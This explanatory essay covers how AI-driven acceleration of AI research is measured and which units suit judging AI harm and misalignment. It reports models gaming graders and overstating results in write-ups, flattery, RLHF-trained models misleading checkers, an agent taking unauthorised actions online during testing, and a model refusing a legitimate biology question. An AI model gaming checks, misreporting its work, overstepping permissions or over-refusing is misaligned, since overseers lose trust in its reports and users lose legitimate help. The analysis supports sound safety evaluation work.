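AI companies use four main measures to describe how much AI helps their research. The share of code written is the fraction of new code that AI writes. The share of research tasks completed is how often AI succeeds at the tasks researchers give it. Researcher time saved is the difference between how long the same work takes with and without AI. The rate of progress compares how fast the company's models are improving now with how fast they improved earlier. Only this last measure directly shows whether stronger models will come sooner.

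Imagine a laboratory where researchers work 40 hours a week. AI now writes 90% of the code and completes half of the tasks it gets, which saves each researcher 12 hours. If researchers spend those hours on more of the same research, they do 40/28, or 1.43 times, as much as before. But they also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

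pace of software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computers, software progress is √1.43 ≈ 1.2 times as fast. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. If the added computing power accounts for half of all progress and keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.1 times as fast as before.

| Unit | Result for the same laboratory |
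|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% |
| Share of research tasks completed by AI | 50% |
| Researcher time saved | 30% |
| Rate of progress | 10% faster |

AI has transformed the laboratory in the first row, but the change in the last row is so small that it would be hard to detect in a noisy series of benchmark scores.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. But he calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and AI-written code may well be less concise.

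Another flaw in measuring the share of work done by AI, according to Redwood Research, is that having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines of code a day and now writes 1,000, of which AI writes 900. If those 900 lines produce charts that nobody would have bothered to make by hand, AI does 90% of the coding, but the research has hardly changed.

Time saved can mislead in the same way. If AI makes a chart in half an hour that would have taken five hours, the work looks ten times as fast, even if the chart is worth only ten minutes of work. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (how much more useful the work is to the person, the team or its leaders).

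Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a more careful unit, "serial labour acceleration". The acceleration is fourfold if the company would be just as happy to give up all its AI assistance in exchange for having its technical staff do everything, including thinking and sitting in meetings, four times as fast. This measures AI's help by its value to the company, much as willingness-to-accept surveys measure a product's value to consumers. By this definition, "four times as productive" is a strong claim, and according to the post, a fourfold acceleration at Anthropic is very unlikely.

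### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the rate of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The data included measures of each stage of training, the computing power it used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI helping to build better AI. METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

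METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

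The result depends on how METR analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

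If benchmarks underrate a model in the middle of the period, they make the earlier gain look too small and the later gain too large, which overstates the speedup. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points in one year and 29 in the next, so progress appears to be 1.9 times as fast in the second year. If the benchmarks underrated the model at the end of the first year by 3 points, the true gains were 18 and 26, and progress was only 1.4 times as fast.

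Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up its competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety research, before METR had reached any conclusion.

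The redacted evidence might make the case for a doubling stronger than it looks to outsiders. But METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about some of them. The conclusion therefore rests heavily on METR's judgment. METR has good reason to be accurate because its reputation depends on it, but it also needs companies to keep giving it access, and it acknowledges that it could lose that access by criticising redactions.

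### A jump or a steeper slope

A doubled average could reflect a single jump or a lasting faster pace. The scores of the unreleased models are evidence against a single jump, because they also show a steeper slope. Mowshowitz writes that without them, one could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos, its most capable class of model, and then continued at its earlier pace.

Progress may have both jumped once and sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. METR's recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A jump of 5 points followed by growth of 24 points a year would also add 29 points in the first year, but only 24 in each year after that. A forecast made at the end of the first year that assumed 29 points a year would therefore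 be 5 points too high after one year and 10 points too high after two.

These calculations all assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which Lewis disputes for the original index. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. They consist mostly of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so they may be a poor measure of vaguer work, such as deciding which experiment to run. Epoch AI expressed the same reservation about the acceleration it found in 2024.

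A unit called effective compute avoids some of these problems. METR defines the effective compute gained between two models as how many times the older model's computing power a company would have needed to match the newer model using the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice as much computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, the gain is fourfold. This is a ratio scale, so "twice as fast" has a clear meaning. However, researchers still need a test to decide when two models perform equally well. They also have to extrapolate, because training with old algorithms at a much larger scale would be very expensive. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which would help outsiders extrapolate, are among the redacted material.

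### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, meeting it requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic wrote there that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated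 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's report that the observed pace was already enough.

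The AECI's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the pace is above or below 2. Including expectations in the rule therefore makes sense, because a company can measure a change in slope only after it has built several new models. However, expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements.

### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

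Cotra estimates how much AI would have to increase researchers' work to double the overall pace of AI progress. If software and training compute each used to account for half of progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old overall pace. She uses a range of two to three times for this speedup. In her model, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so researchers would need to do four to nine times as much work. She raises this to about ten times because the easiest improvements come first and later ones take more effort.

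Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But the match is weak evidence. METR's first trial with programmers showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time. METR also reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that the staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

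Cotra's estimate also assumes that the computing power for experiments hasn't grown faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably has. A company whose researchers can suddenly test many more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computers for testing them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different use of the machines. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

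software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

To triple software progress through labour alone, researchers have to do 7.4 times as much work. If R&D compute triples too, they only have to do three times as much. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

When two inputs multiply each other, however, there is no single right way to divide the credit. Suppose labour and experiment compute both quadruple. In Cotra's model, software progress becomes √(4 × 4) = 4 times as fast, while either change alone would only have doubled it. Each change alone would add 100% of the original pace, but together they add 300%, and the remaining 100% comes only from having both. If the company bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers so productive, one could even credit AI with the whole increase.

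Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that restrict R&D compute as a way to slow progress. OpenAI's experience suggests that such rules would have to be broad. In August 2026 the company tightened security around GPT-6 Astra, and the computing power for training work on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. But its researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

The cause also matters for forecasts, because if better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is more cautious. He agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But part of the recent gain came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains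 models by rewarding success. He also thinks that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, even though it hasn't prevented a doubling.

### OpenAI's tasks and Google DeepMind's steady trend

OpenAI has published much more about its agents' daily activity. By mid-August 2026, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher's use of AI cost over $600 a day at list prices in August and $2,400 in October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports daily bills of up to $23,000. These figures measure what goes into the research, so an agent that works for eight hours and fails still counts as a full workday.

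Counting completed tasks comes closer to measuring results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The 46% success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give AI. Suppose a researcher has 40 tasks a month and gives AI the 10 she thinks it can do, of which it completes about 5. If she later trusts a better model with 30 tasks, including harder ones, and the success rate stays at 46%, it completes about 14. The success rate can therefore stay the same while AI completes three times as many of her tasks.

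In OpenAI's September analysis, an AI system judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may be the ones that require the most judgment. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to lag behind these measures because the steps that are hardest to automate will slow it down. Each researcher who runs experiments now runs more than ever, but OpenAI also has far more computing power than in 2025.

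*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, yet the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

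About a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). He may have meant newer models than the October report covered, but both statements could also be true of the same period. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI to keep its old pace. A steady trend would then hide a large contribution from AI, which the company would notice only if it stopped using the AI. However, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, and he has a commercial interest in the claim.

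### Can AI invent a better training method?

Task counts mostly measure work that a researcher has already defined. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested more of the whole job. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a company that relied on its agents' reports would overestimate how much research they had done.

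Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) found a similar pattern in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. At OpenAI, too, high-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what agents write.

Epoch's test sets a high bar, because most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too, and people remember the ones that worked. A fairer comparison would give the same problem and budget to human researchers who don't know the answer. The test also covers only one invention, and a model that fails at it might succeed at another.

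The result is compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can speed up research without coming up with the ideas. If a researcher has a good idea and needs six months to write the code, fix the bugs and run the experiments, an agent that halves that time brings the improvement forward by three months. METR likewise found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

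Epoch's test is harder to repeat than a task count because each round needs a discovery that no model has been exposed to. Two newer models did better on the test, without fully solving the problem, but they had already been exposed to the human method. AI companies that have suitable new discoveries have good commercial reasons to keep them secret.

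## Units for judging harm and misalignment

Faster AI research leaves people less time to prepare for dangerous models. But the pace of research doesn't show how dangerous a particular model is or whether people can trust its work, and neither do the amount people would pay for the model or the hours it saves.

### Why an index of usefulness is a poor index of danger

The argument assumes that buyers don't pay for harm to others, so an index of usefulness omits that harm, as consumer surplus does. Suppose a million customers each gain $50 a month from a new model, and one of them uses the model for a fraud that costs strangers $80 million. The index rises by $50 million, although people as a whole are worse off.

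Averages also hide rare events. Suppose an AI agent does 10,000 jobs for a firm. It saves $20 on each of 9,999 jobs and destroys records worth $500,000 on the other. Its success rate is 99.99%, but the firm has lost about $300,000. A tester who tried 1,000 jobs would have a 90% chance of missing the failure, and would need to try about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The third premise is that a model nobody can buy has no price and no customers. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, before OpenAI put it on sale. The model could already break into a well-defended test network, but no price index would have included it.

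Finally, the product customers buy has safeguards that the underlying model may lack. AISI has AI companies switch off their cyber safeguards for its tests to find out the most a model can do, and these versions are not for sale. That maximum matters because someone may get around the safeguards or steal the model.

These premises show that a usefulness index can miss danger, but not that it usually does.

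### Do useful and dangerous abilities rise together?

Some abilities make a model both more useful and more dangerous. A model that can follow a long plan and correct its own mistakes, for example, is more useful to both programmers and hackers. If usefulness and danger always rose together, a usefulness index would be a reasonable substitute for a danger index.

One way to check this is AISI's hardest network test, Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But GPT-6 Astra had scored only 0.3 points higher than Sol on Artificial Analysis's composite index. The index ranked the two models correctly, but the small gap between their scores didn't reflect how much more dangerous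 the newer one was.

Other measures of useful work did jump. Astra, for example, scored more than twice as high as Sol on AutomationBench. The network test is also all or nothing, so a small gain in reliability at each step could turn constant failure into constant success. The reply therefore holds for the direction of change, though not for its size, and better performance at useful work is a good reason to test for danger again.

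It can fail even for the direction when the index covers the product rather than the model. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher giving several models a legitimate question about a method for detecting infections. An expert graded Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. The newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer, with a notice that it had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. The improvement in the model therefore made the product less useful to this researcher.

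### Uplift to novices

For misuse, a more direct unit is novice uplift, which is how much more often untrained people succeed at a worrying task when they have AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

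Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The others had only the internet. The tasks were proxies for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial does not rule out a large benefit or a large handicap from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

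The researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But over the eight weeks, their belief that AI was helping declined, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

The uplift is much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on written questions and programming tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was small, with ten people answering all the written questions. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so people could gain more from the same models by learning to use them better.

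*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, argues that a lack of practical skill can't fully explain the weaker laboratory result. In one task, Hong's team had recorded 56 people with AI as requesting the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) finished. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Counting only those 29, the completion rate was 41%.

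Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may understate the remaining obstacles, since people who plan correctly may also work more carefully. Still, the trial is a poor guide to current models, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

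Estimating harm from an uplift ratio also requires a base rate. Suppose 1,000 people attempt something harmful. If one would succeed without AI, a ratio of 1.4 adds 0.4 successes on average, but if 50 would, it adds 20. A trial can't show how many people would make the attempt, and AI may change that number too.

### What an attack costs

In computer crime, an attacker can often try again after a failure, so a natural unit is the cost of a successful attack, which is cost-of-pass applied to harm. Constantin reports that on AISI's test network, the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. Sol never succeeded, so its cost per success has no upper limit.

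A lower cost can make an existing ability worth using, as with the firm that had 100,000 old contracts to check. If a criminal expects an attack on a small firm to bring in $300, the attack loses money at a cost of $429 but is profitable at $168.

The $168 figure doesn't show what a real attack would cost, because the test network had no defenders who could respond, a set-up error gave the models extra starting access, and the models ran without safeguards. It also leaves out the attacker's time and the risk of arrest. But a model that fails a test isn't necessarily harmless. In AISI's earlier tests, Claude Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected a larger budget to help further.

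The cost also matters only to people who can get the model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months in 2025. Open models' safeguards are easy to remove because nobody controls access.

If the current lag held, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. Still, defenders can plan around a lag in months more easily than around a difference in test scores. Measuring the lag, like measuring the price of a fixed level of performance, also doesn't require a capability scale with equal steps.

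### Incidents and insurance premiums

Incident records show what attackers have done, which tests of a model's capabilities do not. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* lists incidents and insurance premiums among the concrete but murky indicators of whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk.

Both have become harder to interpret in 2026. According to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026), clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. Marsh thinks AI played a part in a significant number of them, but it gives no count. Reports can also increase because a broker has more clients or firms notice more attacks. And a count gives a stolen password the same weight as an attack that forces a hospital to close.

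Cyber insurance prices should in principle reflect both the number of incidents and their cost, but they fell. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) reports that US prices were still declining in September, although insurers were paying out a growing share of their premiums in claims. *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) notes that in October, prices still did not reflect the warnings about AI from JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon.

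Competition could explain this, because insurers seeking the same customers can cut prices for a while even as expected losses rise. Part of the risk also lies outside cyber insurance. Recamara (2026), in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*, points to cyber losses gradually spreading into property and casualty policies that weren't priced to cover them. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) adds that small businesses have been slow to buy cover, so their losses hardly affect premiums.

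Total premiums depend on both the price of cover and how much of it firms buy. Claims Journal cites a forecast that total premiums will rise by 6.9% in 2026. If prices fall by 5%, firms would have to buy 12.5% more cover to produce that rise. They might do so because they are more worried or because cover is cheaper.

Premiums are weakest as a measure of catastrophes. A policy that pays at most $10 million costs the insurer the same whether an attack does $10 million or $10 billion in damage. A better series would report incidents and losses per thousand insured firms, but even that would rise only after the harm had started.

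### When the best result matters, and when the worst does

An attacker may need only one success, while a firm that delegates work to AI needs nearly every result to be right. If attempts are independent, the same success rate means very different things to the two:

| Success per attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts | 20 successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | almost 0% |
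| 50% | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 36% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 98% |

A model that succeeds 10% of the time is useless for running a payroll, but an attacker who can use it 20 times will probably succeed at least once. Tests for dangerous abilities should therefore measure a model's best performance, with a large budget, several attempts and no safeguards. Tests of whether a model can safely be given work should repeat ordinary tasks many times and count the serious failures.

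Zero Energy reports a result that answers the first kind of question but leaves the second open. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about one time in 20. The difference between 78% and 100% would matter a great deal to a firm with 1,000 payrolls to run, but hardly at all to an attacker.

Repeated attempts help less when a failure has serious consequences. A failed laboratory procedure can waste weeks, and a failed attack can alert the target, which AISI's test networks don't penalise.

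The worst result also matters when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. An agent also took unauthorised actions on the real internet during one of AISI's routine tests, so AISI had to notify GitHub. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and it knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. A single incident shows such behaviour is possible, but estimating how often it happens requires knowing how many comparable runs had no such incident.

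### Work that looks good and work that is good

If people can't easily check a model's work, it may learn to produce work that looks right but isn't. A useful unit for judging alignment, meaning whether a model does what people want, is therefore the gap between the share of its work that people accept at first and the share that passes a thorough check.

Suppose 60% of an old model's reports are sound, and people accept 70% of all its reports. For a new model, 70% are sound and people accept 95%. The acceptance rate has risen 25 points, but the share of sound reports has risen only 10. If people accept every sound report, the share of accepted reports with hidden faults rises from 14% to 26%, so users have more reason to distrust the reports they accept, even though the new model is better.

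Flattery widens this gap. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a trial had liked the new version, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the doubts of some expert testers.

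The problem was wider than one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. Flattering answers made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, but participants rated those answers as better and trusted the model more, so a satisfaction survey would have counted the flattery as a benefit.

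Models also cheat on automatically graded tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed. On another set, where less of the scoring method was visible to it, it cheated in under 1% of runs.

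The evidence from 2026 is similar. Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method, and both overstated their results. The Center for AI Safety's automatic judge accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did, so people would have rejected at least 64% of those it accepted. A client who relied on the judge would have paid for a lot of bad work, though this doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 meant to mislead anyone.

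Training a model to win approval can widen the gap between the ratings its answers get and their true quality, even if nobody intends it. Suppose an answer's rating is its quality plus its charm, which includes flattery, confidence and neat presentation. If quality and charm are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, an answer rated four points above average is on average two points better and two points more charming. Selecting answers rated eight points above average doubles both, so the gap grows from two points to four. Once quality becomes hard to improve, most further gains in rating must come from charm.

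*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) found this effect when people had only a few minutes to check each answer. After training on human approval, the model was more convincing but no better at the tasks. People accepted its incorrect answers 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming.

Approval is still a good training signal where people can tell whether the work is right. Where they can't, a firm can estimate how often accepted work is faulty by thoroughly checking a random sample of it. If 10 of 200 pieces are faulty, the fault rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 9%. The firm should keep the results of these checks out of training, because otherwise the model may learn to pass them too.

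### What a safeguard costs in lost usefulness

AI companies usually report how many harmful requests a safeguard stops. On a set of prompts designed to get around its rules, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But if someone makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through falls only from over 99% with Sol to 59% with Astra, unless the company blocks the account first. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biology information despite the models' safeguards.

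A refusal rate for harmful requests is easy to raise, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Companies should also report how often a safeguard refuses legitimate requests and what those refusals cost:

cost of a safeguard = legitimate requests refused × (value of the answer − value of the next best option)

If a model wrongly refuses 20,000 requests a month and users lose $3 each time by turning to another source, the refusals cost them $60,000 a month. The biologist whose question Opus 5.5 refused lost little, since the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro answered it for 5 cents and scored 85%. If every other model had refused too, the biologist would have lost the full value of the answer.

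The same alternatives also reduce the benefit of a safeguard, because refusing a harmful request prevents less harm if an open model will answer it just as well. Nobody can estimate the prevented harm precisely, but if two safeguards stop the same share of harmful requests, a company can still choose the one that refuses fewer legitimate ones.

### Levels for thresholds and steps for forecasts

A safety threshold needs to be meaningful, and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is meaningful because it describes what a model can do. According to OpenAI, a model reaches the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. A threshold of 165 on a capability index would be more precise but less meaningful, because nobody knows what a model that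 scores 165 could do to a hospital's network.

A scale doesn't need equal steps to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 1, 2 and 3 on a danger scale, and a score of 5 marks the dangerous level. Squaring every number changes the scores to 1, 4 and 9 and the dangerous level to 25. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and both place the newest model below the threshold.

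The two scales give different forecasts. On the first, models gain one point a year and reach the threshold in two years. On the second, they gained 5 points in the latest year, and at that pace they would reach the threshold in 3.2 years. A regulator who has to finish a new rule before then needs to know which scale has meaningful steps.

Units such as dollars have meaningful steps, but a forecaster still has to choose which trend to extend. The median cost of breaking into AISI's network fell by $261, or 61%, from one model to the next. Another $261 fall would take it below zero, while another 61% fall would take it to about $66. Still, anyone can check a forecast in dollars against the next test, whereas a forecast on an arbitrary scale may only reflect how the scale's designers spaced the numbers.

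| Question about risk | Unit | What the scale needs |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model reached a dangerous level? | Best performance on a described task, without safeguards | Order and a meaningful level |
| How much does AI help novices do harm? | Success rate with AI compared with the rate without it | A true zero, and a known base rate |
| Can criminals afford an attack? | Cost per success against a fixed target | A true zero |
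| How long do defenders have before anyone can use an ability? | Months by which open models trail closed ones | Order on the test, equal steps in time |
| Is actual harm increasing? | Incidents and losses per thousand firms | A true zero, and consistent reporting |
| Is it safe to delegate a task? | Serious failures per thousand ordinary runs | A true zero |
| Does a model's work deserve the trust people give it? | Share accepted at first minus share that survives a thorough check | Equal steps and a true zero |
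| Is a safeguard worth its cost? | Harm prevented and legitimate value lost | A common unit, such as money |
| When will models reach a dangerous level? | Trend in performance or cost on the described task | A meaningful level and meaningful steps |
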